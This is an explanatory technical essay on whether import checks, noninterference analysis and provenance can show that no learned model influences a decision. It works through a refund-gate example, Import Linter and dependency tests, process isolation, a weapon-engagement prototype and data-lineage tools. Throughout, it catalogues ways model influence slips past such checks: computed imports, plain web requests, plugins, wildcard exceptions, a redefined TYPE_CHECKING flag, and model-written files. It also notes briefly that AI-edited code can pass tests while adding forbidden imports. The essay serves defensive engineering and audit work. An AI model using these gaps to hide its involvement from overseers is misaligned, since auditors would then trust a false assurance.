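# Import Restrictions, Information Flow and Provenance as Evidence That No Learned Model Influences a Decision

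## What counts as a learned model influencing a decision?

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a language model or classifier. Companies now run these models alongside software that grants access, approves payments or lets an automated agent act. Many of the teams behind that software say that no learned model is in the decision path. They enforce this with an import check, an automated test that fails the build if the decision code (the code that computes an outcome such as approve or refuse) loads a forbidden model library. How much the check proves depends on what "in the decision path" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

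The reasons for wanting the property are practical. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026) is a design record for a toolkit that checks an AI agent's actions before they are carried out. The design keeps large language models (LLMs) out of the allow-or-deny decision and uses declarative rules instead, written in plain configuration files or in policy languages such as Rego and Cedar. Microsoft wanted outcomes that a test can reproduce and an auditor can trace, and that do not depend on "model mood, prompt quality" or on whether an outside inference service is up. Speed was also a reason, since an LLM-based guard adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds and a rule takes less than one.

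Manipulation is another worry, because instructions in a prompt share one stream with user input and with text that an attacker may control, as Microsoft points out in announcing a later layer of the same toolkit. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues more generally that a prompt can guide a model but cannot guarantee what it will do, so the system should decide who may see what before anyone writes the prompt.

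In its record, Microsoft acknowledges the drawback that reasoning about open text has to happen elsewhere, for instance when humans draft the policies. The record does not prohibit them from using a model to help with the drafting.

### A refund gate

A shop might automate refunds with a gate that approves a request if the amount is at most the limit for the customer's tier, and refuses it otherwise. There are two tiers, and the gate reads both limits from a file called limits.json.

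```python
import json

def decide(amount, tier):
    with open("limits.json") as file:
        limits = json.load(file)   # {"standard": 200, "gold": 500}
    return "approve" if amount <= limits[tier] else "refuse"
```

Once a week, a separate job sends the latest fraud reports to a language model, requests new limits and writes them to limits.json. The gate imports only a standard library for reading files, so it passes the import check. This week the standard limit is 200, so a standard customer who asks for 150 gets the money. If the model had returned 100, the same code would have refused the same request.

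### Influence and noninterference

Write the decision as f(s, u). Here u is the model's output, and s is the state, meaning everything else that bears on the result: the amount, the tier, the code of the gate. The model has no influence on the decision if, for every state s and all possible outputs u and u′,

f(s, u) = f(s, u′).

One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that the model has no influence. When s is a request for 150 from a standard customer, the gate approves it if u = 200 and refuses it if u′ = 100, so the model influences the gate.

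The idea comes from computer security, where it is called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) considers computers with many users, some of whom must not learn what others do. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands changes what the second group can see. Formally, for any sequence of commands, the second group must see the same output when the first group's commands from that set are deleted. This test deletes commands, while the formula above varies an output, but the two tests agree for a deterministic machine because if every run matches the version with those commands deleted, then two runs that differ only in those commands also match each other.

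In their first worked example, if the commands that create, write, modify or delete file F do not interfere with a user, then none of them can change what the user reads from F. With the weekly job in place of the commands and the gate in place of the user, the property fails.

The definition was originally meant for secrecy, but it also works for trust. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) note in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program, reverses the roles, so that the untrusted input must not reach the trusted output. For the refund gate, the model's answer is the untrusted input and the verdict is the trusted output.

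*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) applies this reading to verdicts and calls it decision noninterference. In every case, the verdict must have the same probability distribution whatever the value of a state that should not affect it. On a deterministic system, this means the verdict must be the same. A pair of runs can therefore expose a violation, but a single run cannot. For example, an approved refund of 150 reveals nothing about the model's part in the decision until someone repeats the request under a different limit. A log of past decisions helps only if it contains two requests that are identical except for the limit.

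### Why a dependency is not yet an influence

Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, restate the idea for one component and one state at a time. They built a trading system in which LLM analysts send structured reports to a rule-based coordinator, which then sets stock weights and cash reserves. To ask whether an analyst can affect a decision at all, they define structural reachability. For a component m, a decision f and a state s,

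R(m, f; s) = 1 if some admissible outputs u and u′ of m give f(s, u) ≠ f(s, u′), and 0 otherwise.

This is noninterference negated at a single state. The component has no influence only if R is 0 at every state.

Jia and colleagues attach two warnings to the formula. One is that a dependency edge, a line in a diagram showing that code reads a component's output, does not establish influence. In their own system, the macroeconomic analyst returns a numerical score and a recommended action, which they call its stance. In one configuration the coordinator computes the cash reserve from the score and only reports the stance; in another it maps the stance to a cash reserve. The coordinator reads the analyst's output in both, but the stance affects the reserve only in the second. The refund gate would have a similar edge without influence if limits.json also contained a comment giving the model's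 reasons and the gate only copied that comment to a log. Goguen and Meseguer had already complained that the flow analyses of their day chained together everything that "potentially flows" and so produced many cases that cannot actually occur.

Conversely, seeing no change at one state does not rule out change at another. Suppose the weekly job may write only limits between 100 and 500. R is 0 for a refund of 50, because it goes through under every limit in that range, and a tester who tried only small refunds would wrongly conclude that the model has no influence on the gate. For a refund of 150, R is 1. R also depends on the range of admissible outputs. If the job rejected any limit below 160, the model could not affect a refund of 150 but could still affect one of 180. A claim that a model has no influence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the outputs the model could have produced,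 including those it has never produced.

### A causal question

Tschantz and colleagues proved that noninterference is the absence of a causal effect, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it. Pearl describes a system as a set of assignments, each of which computes one variable from others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its assignment with a constant. With the other inputs Z fixed at z, X has an effect on Y if two settings of X give Y different probability distributions.

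The proof translates any system with inputs and outputs into such a set of assignments, with a variable for every input and output at every time step. Interference then exists exactly when the restricted inputs affect the protected outputs under some fixed sequence of the other inputs. In the refund gate, the intervention would be to replace the line "limit := the model's answer" with "limit := 200", then with "limit := 100", and compare the verdicts on the same request.

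The result matters here because an import graph contains no such information. The graph records which modules load which, whereas influence depends on what would have happened had a value been different. A gate can import a model library without any model influencing its decision, for example if it uses only the library's text-cleaning function. A model can also influence a decision without such an import, as in the refund gate.

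Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, drew a similar contrast between noninterference and the access-control rules that preceded it. Noninterference states a policy and leaves the mechanism open, whereas access-control rules describe a mechanism, and it is easy to build a system that obeys them but is obviously insecure. A ban on imports, like an access-control rule, describes a mechanism.

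Under the causal reading, whether a model influences a decision can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Tschantz and colleagues studied Google's advertising from the outside. Google might pass a fact about a visitor to an advertiser, who could then change what it sends back, so that the visitor sees different ads. This counts as interference if the system includes the advertisers, but not if it is Google alone with the advertisers' inputs held fixed. Similarly, the model's answers can't change the refund gate's verdicts if limits.json is treated as a fixed input, but they can if the system includes the gate, the file and the weekly job. Anyone who relies on an import check of the gate's code has already chosen the narrower boundary, perhaps without noticing.

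An analysis that checks for influence is sound if it never reports "no influence" when some exists, though it may raise false alarms. An unsound analysis can miss real influence, so its clean result is evidence but not proof. Tschantz and colleagues showed that an analyst who can only feed inputs to a closed system and observe its outputs cannot soundly certify noninterference, because the system might react to an input the analyst never tried.

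### Three claims under one phrase

The claim that no model is in the decision path can mean that the system calls no model while it decides, that no model-derived data enters the decision, or that no model shaped the system. Model-derived data is any file, value, rule or code whose content depends on a model's output. The refund gate satisfies the claim about calls but not the claim about data. Whether it also fails the claim about shaping depends on whether its limits count as data or as part of the design.

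Determinism is weaker evidence for the claim about calls than it seems, although engineers often cite it. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the newer policy layer of the toolkit, promises the same verdict for the same manifest, snapshot, mode and dispatcher outputs, that is, for the same configuration and inputs. But the manifest can name annotators, and an annotator may be a classifier or an LLM. The runtime puts their results in a field called "annotations" before the policy runs. A rule that denies an action whenever an LLM judge scores it as risky is deterministic, but its verdict depends on the judge's score. In the notation above, determinism means that f gives one answer for each pair (s, u), while noninterference requires that the answer stay the same when only u changes.

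Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* still list the rule against LLMs in the decision loop as accepted. The annotators are compatible with that rule if the loop begins when the policy engine starts and the judge has finished by then. But under that reading, "during the decision" covers only milliseconds, which excludes the refund gate's model because it ran days earlier. The claim about calls also doesn't specify which models count. Microsoft's record names only LLMs, but a fraud classifier is also a learned model, and a team that bans language-model libraries may have one running upstream without thinking of it as AI.

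A banking check similar to the refund gate illustrates the claim about data. *The ground truth, made executable* (Panayotov, 2026) describes a check on settlement breaks, which are cases where a bank and its counterparty disagree about the amount due on a trade. The check allows a break to be closed if the difference is within a tolerance set in a configuration file, 250 for dollars and 230 for euros. In the demonstration, the file lists a risk committee as the approver of those numbers. An AI agent can ask for a verdict but can supply only the case identifier, so there is no field through which a number from the model could enter the check.

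Strictly, one model-derived item, the identifier, does enter. It selects the case but does not affect the verdict for that case. Under the definition of influence, once the case is included in s, no output of the agent changes f. Panayotov's check and the refund gate both compare an amount with a number from a file. They differ only in who chose that number, and an import check would return the same result for both.

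The hard part of the claim about data is deciding how far back to trace a value's derivation. If a fraud analyst reads the model's summary and then types 100 into limits.json, a person wrote the value, but it may still depend on what the model wrote. Goguen and Meseguer meant their definition to cover systems with manual components, so under that definition the analyst is part of the system.

An influence can also persist after its source is shut down. Suppose the shop moves customers to a lower tier after three refusals, then shuts down the weekly job and fixes the limits permanently. Last month's limits would still have an effect through the tiers. Jia and colleagues distinguish same-state comparisons, which hold such leftover effects fixed, from full-path comparisons, which let them develop. In the shop's case, a same-state comparison would find no influence, while a full-path comparison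 would find the old influence. Both results would be correct because the comparisons measure different things.

Panayotov acknowledges that his settlement check fails the claim about shaping. He reports that a model wrote the check, although no model runs in it. The model also drafted the specification behind the code, and in the process produced a question about what a dollar tolerance should mean for a break in euros. Panayotov, acting as the policy's owner, answered that each currency needs its own limit and that a break in any currency without one goes to a person. His answer added a new clause to the bank's policy. The code can't be treated as a fixed part of s in this case, because it varies with u. Testing for influence would mean working out what code and policy would exist if the model had written something else, and nobody has a list of those alternatives. The claim also sets no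 minimum for how much shaping counts, so read strictly, it covers the autocomplete in a programmer's editor.

The three claims leave open whether timing is part of the decision. Suppose the weekly job locks limits.json for five seconds while it writes, so a customer gets the same answer five seconds late. If the only possible values of f are "approve" and "refuse", the delay does not count as influence. But if the payment provider treats two seconds of silence as a refusal, and the lock lasts longer when the model produces more text, a long output can cause a refund to be refused even though the model's limits would have allowed it.

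## What does an import check inspect, and what does a pass prove?

A passing import check supports the claim that a system calls no model while it decides. The evidence is indirect because the check reads the source code without running it. With Import Linter, an open-source tool for Python, a team writes a contract that lists which modules must not import which others, and the command `lint-imports` fails if the code breaks the contract.

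The command parses every source file in the package and picks out the import statements. A library called Grimp turns these into an import graph, with an edge for each import. The command then searches the graph for a chain of edges that starts in the decision code and ends at a forbidden module. If it finds one, it exits with an error and the build fails.

Suppose the shop keeps its refund software in one Python package called refunds, with the gate in gate.py and the weekly job in limits_job.py. The contract type that Import Linter's *Forbidden* documents fits the case:

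```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = refunds
include_external_packages = True

[importlinter:contract:gate-without-models]
name = Gate must not import a model library
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    refunds.gate
forbidden_modules =
    anthropic
    openai
    transformers
```

Here anthropic and openai are client libraries for those companies' models, and transformers is a library for running models locally. The report ends like this:

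```
Gate must not import a model library KEPT

Contracts: 1 kept, 0 broken.
```

The graph behind this result has three edges. The gate imports json, and the weekly job imports json and anthropic. No chain of imports leads from the gate to anthropic, so the contract holds, even though the two programs share a package and the weekly job calls a model.

Suppose a developer, while tidying up, makes the gate import a rounding function from limits_job.py. The gate now imports anthropic indirectly, through the job, which breaks the contract. Import Linter follows indirect imports unless the team sets `allow_indirect_imports`, and by default it also checks any submodules of the gate.

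Import checks work best against accidents of this kind. They take little effort, and a team can run one before every commit with the short hook in Import Linter's *Run the linter*. Human reviewers can easily miss a single import line in a large change. archfit (2026), an architecture checker that uses Grimp for its Python analysis, gives a newer reason to run import checks: code edited by an AI agent may pass all its tests and still contain an import that the architecture forbids.

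### Gaps in the graph

With `include_external_packages` switched on, third-party libraries appear in the graph, but only as single nodes. Grimp's *Usage* and Import Linter's *Usage* both warn that the graph leaves out any imports those libraries make. If the gate used a third-party currency converter that imported openai, the contract would still hold. The team could name the converter as a second root package so that Grimp analyses its source too, but the team would have to do this for every library the gate uses.

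A contract also has to forbid an external library by its top-level name. Google's Gemini library for Python is imported as google.genai, so the contract would have to forbid all of google, including Google's storage client. A team that needs the storage client would then be tempted to write an exception.

Exceptions are easy to add. Import Linter's *Contract types* describes a setting, `ignore_imports`, that lists imports for the tool to overlook. The tool reports a contract as kept even if one of these imports would have broken it. The setting accepts wildcards, so one line can exempt many imports. An auditor therefore learns little from a KEPT result without reading the configuration file, though each exception is written there and shows up in code review.

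Another setting drops imports that exist only for type checking. Python programmers put these under the line `if TYPE_CHECKING:`. Type-checking tools read them, but Python skips them when the program runs, so leaving them out is reasonable. However, Grimp recognises the line by its wording and does not check that `TYPE_CHECKING` comes from Python's typing module. If a programmer defined their own variable called `TYPE_CHECKING` and set it to `True`, an import under it would load a library at run time and still be missing from the graph.

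Imports that a program constructs while running are a larger gap. Python's `importlib.import_module` takes a module's name as a string, which the program can read from a file or assemble from pieces. No import statement names the library, so the parser misses it. archfit has a separate scanner for such calls because the static dependency graph does not show them. JavaScript has the same problem. Oxc's *import/no-dynamic-require* documents a rule against computed module names, partly because some static analysers cannot resolve them.

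A team can respond by checking imports as they happen. The tool import-guard does this for Python, including dynamic imports. By default, it also reports forbidden modules loaded indirectly through another library, which a static graph misses when that library is external. According to its documentation, imports may take 1.5 to 2 times as long, and enabling it is recommended only during development. A run-time guard also checks only the imports that occur in a given run. If the gate loads a model library only for refunds above 10,000, and no test includes such a refund, the guard won't report the import.

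### Reaching a model without an import

A program can use a model without importing a model library. Commercial models are available through ordinary web requests, which the gate could send using Python's standard library. The import graph would then show an edge to urllib, which a program might also use to fetch exchange rates. The gate could also start another program that calls the model, then read that program's output, and the graph would show only an edge to subprocess.

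Plugins can also hide the link. Python packages can register objects under a shared group name, and Python's *importlib.metadata* explains how a program finds and loads everything in a group. If the gate loaded every plugin in a group called refund_rules, any package installed on the same machine could add a rule that calls a model. The gate's source would not contain the name of that package or of the model library.

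The forbidden list may be incomplete. The contract above names three libraries and would allow a fraud classifier built with scikit-learn or XGBoost, which train models other than language models. An allow-list is safer for code that needs few imports. The refund gate uses only json, so a rule that permits json and rejects everything else would also reject a model library that nobody had thought to ban. import-guard supports such rules.

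codewizard-sherpa, a tool that gathers facts about a code repository and, in later phases, writes fixes for security flaws, tries to close several of these gaps. The gathering stage must not use a language model. codewizard-sherpa's *Phase 00 — Bullet tracer + project foundations* (2026) allows the code to start only one outside program, git, and removes the OpenAI and Anthropic access keys from git's environment. The design uses explicit imports instead of plugin discovery to save start-up time and to keep a hostile package from adding itself. A scan of the source rejects `eval`, `exec` and `__import__` but not `importlib.import_module`, so one common way of computing an import still passes.

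### Testing the dependency list

codewizard-sherpa's main safeguard inspects the package's list of dependencies. codewizard-sherpa's *ADR-0002* (2026), a design record from May 2026, describes a test that runs on every proposed change and adds five to ten seconds to the automated checks. The test asks Python for the dependencies that the installed package declares, intersects that set with five forbidden names (anthropic, langgraph, openai, langchain and transformers), and fails unless the intersection is empty.

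The dependency test, as described, checks only direct dependencies. According to the record, it also catches indirect ones, and a rule against import statements was rejected because it would miss them. But the test reads the `requires` attribute, which returns the dependencies declared by the named package, according to Python's documentation. It does not include the dependencies of those dependencies. If codewizard-sherpa relied on a report-writing library that in turn relied on openai, the set would contain the report-writing library but not openai, and the test would pass.

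The check can miss even direct dependencies, because Python returns each one as a string that includes any version limits. codewizard-sherpa declares its dependencies in forms such as "click>=8.1" and "pydantic>=2.7". Set intersection compares whole strings, so "anthropic>=0.30" does not match "anthropic". Taken literally, the expression detects a forbidden library only if it is declared without a version limit.

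codewizard-sherpa does include a safeguard against a broken check. A second test plants anthropic in a made-up project file and requires the check to fail. This is good practice, since a check that has silently stopped working gives the same green result as clean code. But the planted test covers only the form it plants. A bare "anthropic" would trigger the alarm and leave the version problem hidden. Planting "anthropic>=0.30" would expose that problem, and planting a harmless library that itself depends on anthropic would expose the other.

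Cutting each string down to the library's name would make the test fail on libraries that the design permits. Python's list also includes optional dependencies, each with a marker such as "extra == 'test'", and codewizard-sherpa reserves an optional group called agents for language-model libraries. A sounder test would install the package in an empty environment, without the optional groups, and compare the names of everything installed there with the forbidden list. That would cover indirect dependencies, including those of external libraries, which Import Linter does not follow.

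A dependency test still covers the whole package and does not distinguish between its modules. It suits a package in which nothing may use a model. codewizard-sherpa stopped being such a package one week later, when its *Phase 04 — Vuln remediation* (2026) added Anthropic's library so that a model could write difficult fixes. The new design bans model libraries by source folder, using an Import Linter contract and a further test, and lets only one file import anthropic. The document credits its text to a "synthesizer subagent", so an AI system apparently drafted the rules that keep models out of the gathering stage.

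### Lincoln: a clean import graph and a model-drafted rule file

Lincoln is a prototype that decides whether a weapon may engage a target, such as a drone, that other software has proposed. All the sources for what follows come from the project itself. Lincoln's *The compile-and-execute path for command intent* (2026) describes the project's documents as a draft for the judges of a US Army hackathon, and the demonstration as a scripted scenario. Lincoln is a useful case because its documents describe its import tests and its use of a language model in unusual detail.

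The project claims that no language model takes part in the engagement decision and that import tests enforce this. Lincoln's *The language-model perimeter* divides the code into three zones. Packages in the compile zone may use a model to turn a commander's written rules of engagement into a structured file. Ten packages in the execute zone apply that file and may not use a model. Packages in the explain zone may use a model to describe decisions in prose.

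Each execute-zone package has its own test that reads every TypeScript file in the package's source folder, extracts the imports and fails the build if any match a forbidden list. The list covers client libraries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, as well as Ollama and MediaPipe, which run models locally. Lincoln runs the tests on every proposed change and every local type check, so a developer who adds one of these libraries to the policy engine finds out within minutes.

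The tests can miss code that uses a model without importing a model library. For example, Lincoln's user interface sends requests to language models through an internal package called ai-router, and neither imports a model library directly. Both are allowed to use models because they belong to the explain zone. However, the tests as described would still pass if the policy engine imported ai-router, because the forbidden list does not include ai-router and each test reads only its own package's folder. Adding Lincoln's model-calling packages to the list would fix this.

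The import tests cannot establish that the decision path contains no nondeterministic components, although Lincoln also offers them as the place to verify this. A random-number function would pass them. Lincoln's *MissionArtifact → decision* also describes a 150-millisecond limit after which the system blocks any proposal it has not finished evaluating, so the same proposal could get a different verdict on a slower machine.

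The rule file raises a different problem, which better import tests would not solve. Lincoln's *ROE → MissionArtifact* explains how the project produces it:

1. An OpenAI model reads the rules of engagement, as text or as a photograph, and proposes a value for each field of the file, with a reference to the paragraph it came from.
2. An allowlist, which is ordinary deterministic code, rejects unknown kinds of rule, unknown engagement classes, and any rule that would do something other than block when time runs out.
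3. An officer compares the proposed file with the original prose, side by side, and can correct any field.
4. The commander signs the result cryptographically, and the execute-zone software refuses to start if the signature does not match.

According to Lincoln's *The compile-and-execute model*, this signed file is the only thing that passes from the compile zone to the execute zone. The sample file requires two independent confirmations of a target's identity, sets a minimum confidence of between 0.70 and 0.80 for each kind of sensor, and gives the coordinates of the zones where firing is allowed or forbidden. The list of possible checks is part of the engine, but Lincoln states that the file selects which of them apply and supplies their parameters. The refund gate is related to limits.json in the same way.

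In the demonstration, the software that proposes targets recommends firing a 30-millimetre gun at a target described in the script as a likely friendly drone returning to base. The engine blocks the shot for three reasons. The intercept point lies in a no-fire area, the target has neither of its two required confirmations, and the tracking data is 80.6 seconds old against a limit of 30 seconds. The no-fire boundary, the two-confirmation requirement and the 30-second limit all come from the signed file.

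If the model had drawn the no-fire area in the wrong place and nobody had noticed, the engine would still have blocked this shot for the other two reasons. But it might approve a shot at the same place against a confirmed target with fresh data, because the no-fire rule would no longer apply there. The allowlist would not catch the error, because a misplaced area is still a valid area. Lincoln relies on the officer to spot such errors. The import tests give the same result whether or not the officer does, since none of them reads the file.

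Lincoln acknowledges using a model at this stage and calls the boundary "a structural property, not a sufficiency claim". The claim also covers only language models. The engine's confidence score draws on "classifier scores" from sensor processing, and checking for the libraries on the forbidden list would not reveal a trained classifier there.

### Isolating the process

An import check can support the claim that a program imports no model. To show that it calls no model, a team can run the gate as a separate program and use the operating system to restrict what that program can reach. The restriction applies however the code tries to reach a model, so it blocks computed imports, plugins and plain web requests alike.

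The restriction must block network access, so that the gate cannot reach a model provider. This includes loopback connections, which go back to the same machine, because tools such as Ollama serve models locally. The restriction must also prevent the gate from starting a program outside the isolated environment or exchanging messages with one. The environment must also contain no model, because a small classifier can run inside the gate's process without any connection. An import check, a list of installed packages and a search of the files for stored model weights help confirm that it contains none.

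The gate could also call a model through the file system, by writing a question to a shared folder, waiting, and reading the reply a model leaves there. The shop can prevent this by giving the gate a read-only copy of limits.json that stays fixed until the gate has issued its verdict. The request comes in through one narrow channel, the verdict goes out through another, and a separate program makes the payment.

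codewizard-sherpa uses a related control for a different purpose. Its later design wraps Python's network connections and allows only one destination, Anthropic's model service. For the refund gate, the list of permitted destinations would be empty. The designers dropped a standing permission for loopback after a critique showed that it defeated the protection, and they added a filter at the operating-system level. The second layer matters because a wrapper inside Python does not control a program written in another language that the Python code starts.

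### What a pass proves

For the refund gate, a kept contract proves that in the source files the tool read, no chain of import statements leads from refunds.gate to anthropic, openai or transformers. This doesn't cover imports that the configuration ignores or excludes, or imports made by external libraries. Process isolation, if the team sets it up correctly, proves that no model ran inside the gate or answered a call from it while the gate computed the verdict.

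Neither statement covers the contents of limits.json. The gate opens the file with a function call, so the import graph includes the json library that parses it but not the file itself. Isolation controls which files the gate can open, but it has to allow this one because the gate needs to read it.

Tools that check architecture can themselves take input drafted by a model. archfit describes its core as deterministic and free of language models, but it also offers commands that use a model to help write the starting configuration and to draft labels for human review. The core then reads those files, and an import check of the core would pass whether a person or a model had written them.

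Running the gate in isolation does not change this. If a second shop ran the same gate in the same isolated environment, but with limits a manager had set by hand, both shops would get the same line ending in KEPT and the same record of a process with no network access. Telling the two shops apart requires evidence about where the numbers in the file came from.

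## How does model output reach a decision while the system runs?

Even when the refund gate is isolated, it reads data, and other programs choose when it runs and with what arguments. Model output can reach it through the data, the timing or the arguments. Such a path is a run-time route if it operates while the system is running, as when the weekly job rewrites limits.json. There are six main run-time routes. Model-written rules, code and tests form a separate group because they shape a system before it runs.

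### Files, logs, databases and caches

Suppose a fraud model scores every customer each night and saves the scores in the customer database for the shop's investigators. Months later, another team needs a way to assign tiers, so it writes a job that uses the scores to move any customer above 0.8 from gold to standard. The gate receives the tier as a plain word. It might approve a customer's refund of 300 on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday because the job changed the customer's tier overnight, even if a manager had typed the refund limits for both tiers by hand.

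*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls programs like the tier job "undeclared consumers" of a model's predictions. It warns that engineers working to a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient, and that these consumers are hard to detect unless the system restricts access.

Sculley and colleagues also explained why ordinary tools miss the connection. Compilers and linkers find dependencies between pieces of code by analysing the source, but in 2015 similar tools for data were far less common. An import check has the same limit, because the gate, the tier job and the fraud model may share a database table but no modules. The stored value doesn't show that it came from a model either. Sculley and colleagues complained that machine learning systems too often save their output as plain numbers, and said that a prediction should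 carry information about the model that produced it.

If the tier job caches the scores, its copy will keep affecting refunds after the fraud team deletes the originals.

Data-lineage tools, which trace where data comes from and where it goes, have closed part of this gap. Meta's (2025) system analyses source code and logged database queries, reads the configuration of training jobs to link datasets to models, and samples live requests to compare the values that enter a program with those that leave it. In Meta's examples, when a program copies a user's religion into a log, the values match and confidence is high. If the program logs only the number of religions in a list, the values don't match, confidence is low, and a human has to review the pair.

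The refund gate transforms its input in much the same way. Comparing values could link the model's answer to limits.json, because the number 200 appears in both, but it could not link limits.json to the word "approve". Establishing that second link would require analyzing the gate's source code.

According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), the lineage system continuously tracks data flows across the company's entire infrastructure. The graph has billions of edges, according to Jha and Aydin's *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (2026). Other companies can use OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage across platforms, which Obuchowski presented in *Cross-Platform Data Lineage with OpenLineage, A Foundational Layer for Data Reliability* (2025).

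By 2026, a company can find many undeclared consumers automatically once it has catalogued its data, which took Meta several years. The lineage graph could still miss a spreadsheet that an analyst exports and edits by hand, and a lineage edge, like any dependency edge, does not establish influence.

### Configuration values and thresholds

The refund limits reach the gate as configuration. Sculley and colleagues noted that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought.

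An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, shows that a data file can disrupt a system without any change to the code that reads it. Cloudflare's bot-management service uses a machine learning model to score each request for signs of automation. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits it uses as input. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query regenerates this file every five minutes.

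On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database. The query did not specify which database to read columns from, so it began to return duplicates. The feature file normally held about 60 features, and the software that routes traffic had a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and customers' sites returned errors for about three hours.

A database query generated the file, which a learned model was due to read, so the outage is not a case of a model influencing a decision. Cloudflare's later account, *Code Orange*, is easy to misread on this point because it attributes the outage to a failed rollout of the machine learning classifier. The outage is relevant because a file written by a model could have been distributed the same way.

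For part of the outage, Cloudflare's engineers had updated only some of the database machines, so each run of the query could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network recovered and failed again as the files alternated, which made for an accidental test of the file's influence. An import check of the traffic software would have given the same result whether the network was working or failing.

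Cloudflare promised in response to treat configuration files it generates itself as cautiously as files from users. By May 2026 it was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring, as it does with new software. These measures should catch a file that breaks the system, but they would do little about a limits.json in which a model had replaced 200 with 100, because the gate would read the new limit without error and refuse more refunds.

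### Selection and omission

A model can also influence a decision by choosing which records the decision code sees, even if it alters none of them. Suppose a manager sets the standard limit at 200 by hand and the shop applies it monthly, so the gate adds a customer's earlier refunds to the new request. A standard customer who has already received refunds of 80, 50 and 20 this month asks for another 90.

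| Earlier refunds the gate reads | Total with the new request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 50 and 20 (all of them) | 240 | refuse |
| 80 and 20 (a model filtered out 50) | 190 | approve |
| 80 and 50 (the top two in a model's ranking) | 220 | refuse |
| 50 and 20 (the top two in a different ranking) | 160 | approve |

Every number in the table is authentic, so if the payment system had signed each record cryptographically, all the signatures would be valid in all four rows. Signatures on individual records cannot expose the missing record, but an independent count of the customer's refunds would.

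Databases now offer this kind of filtering as a standard feature. Snowflake's *AI_FILTER for filtering with natural language predicates (General availability)* (2026) announced a function that lets a query select rows by a condition in plain language. One example returns only the reviews whose authors enjoyed the restaurant. A program uses the function by sending the database a query as text, so the import graph shows a database client and no model library. If a separate job ran the query and saved the results in a table, the gate's source would contain no trace of the filter.

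A model that only sorts a program's input can also change the result, if the program depends on the order of the records. *What came first*, by Neuteboom, describes a Cloudflare incident from January 2026 in which order had this effect, though no model was involved. Cloudflare runs a service that looks up the network addresses of websites, and a change intended to save memory moved some records to the end of the service's answers. Most client programs still worked, but some read the records strictly in sequence and ignored the address because it came before the record needed to interpret it. Those programs treated the answer as empty, although every record was present and correct.

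### Branching, absence and failure

Model output can determine whether the gate runs at all. *Branch on an answer*, from the documentation for the open-source job scheduler Apache Airflow, describes a component that gives a language model a list of possible next tasks. The model picks one, or several if the developer allows it, and Airflow skips the rest. In the example, the model sends a support ticket to a billing, sign-in or general task, each of which is a plain function.

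The shop could use this component to send each refund request either to the gate or to a clerk. The gate would read no model-derived data, but a customer it refuses might have got the money from the clerk. An import check misses this because it covers only what the gate imports, and it is the workflow file that imports both the gate and the Airflow component.

The presence of a file can also carry model output. A fraud model might create an empty file named after each suspicious customer, and the gate might refuse a refund if the customer's file exists. The import graph would show only a standard library for handling files. A lineage tool that compares values would have nothing to compare, because the file is empty.

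Failures can have a similar effect. According to Snowflake's *AI_FILTER*, if the function can't process a row, it returns NULL (the database's marker for a missing value) by default, and the query still completes. A SQL filter keeps only rows for which the condition is true, so it drops that row. If the function failed on the record of the 50 refund, the gate would approve the request for 90, just as if the model had judged the record irrelevant.

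During Cloudflare's November outage, customers on an older version of its traffic software saw no errors, but the software gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers' rules for blocking bots worked as written, but because they used this score, which the model had not properly computed, they would have blocked large numbers of real visitors.

Fallbacks need the same scrutiny. Cloudflare's systems now keep the last good configuration if a new file is unreadable, and if there is no old one, the bot-management service lets traffic through. This is sensible, but it lets the form of a model's output affect the decision. Suppose the refund model outputs a new standard limit of 100, down from 200, but puts the number in a sentence that the weekly job can't parse. The job leaves last week's file in place, and a refund of 150 goes through. This week's output determined which limit applied, even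 though the file contains none of it.

### Learned components below the application

A database's query planner chooses how to carry out a query, for instance which tables to combine first. To choose well, it estimates how many rows each step will produce. IBM's Db2 database can make these estimates with neural networks, as Strain, Tran and Ostan (2025) explain in *Significant Performance Improvements with AI Join Cardinality Estimates in Db2 version 12.1.3*. An administrator can turn this on with one database setting, without changing the source code of the programs that query the database.

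Learned planners are not yet the norm. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) found that companies still hesitate to deploy them, partly because they are hard to debug and can make some queries slower. But a team that uses a hosted database may not know whether the database's planner contains a model.

A neural network's estimates can affect which plan a database planner selects but usually not the query's answer, because the planner selects only among plans that answer the query correctly. A bad estimate may therefore make the query slow, but not its answer wrong. *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components* (Amiri, Kraska and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to components written by AI coding agents, and it also holds for a neural network. It assumes that the component is deterministic, always finishes, doesn't crash and doesn't modify anything outside its task.

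A component that proposes part of the answer needs a check. In one experiment, an agent wrote code to find where a key belongs in a sorted list. The database checks the proposed position against the neighbouring entries and runs an ordinary search if the check fails. Only one position can pass, so the code cannot affect the answer as long as the check and the search use the same version of the list.

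Amiri and colleagues count any result that the query permits as correct, and some queries permit several. PostgreSQL's *Sorting Rows* explains that without an explicit sort, a query returns rows in an unspecified order that depends partly on the query plan. If such a query also limits the number of rows, PostgreSQL's documentation warns that the result is an unpredictable subset. Sorting by date may not be enough, because MySQL can return rows with the same date in any order, and that order may vary with the plan.

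In the monthly-limit example, a query for any two of the customer's earlier refunds could return 80 and 50 under one query plan and 50 and 20 under another. The gate would refuse the request in the first case and approve it in the second, though either pair would be a correct result for the query. Reading all the refunds, or sorting them by a unique identifier before taking two, avoids the problem.

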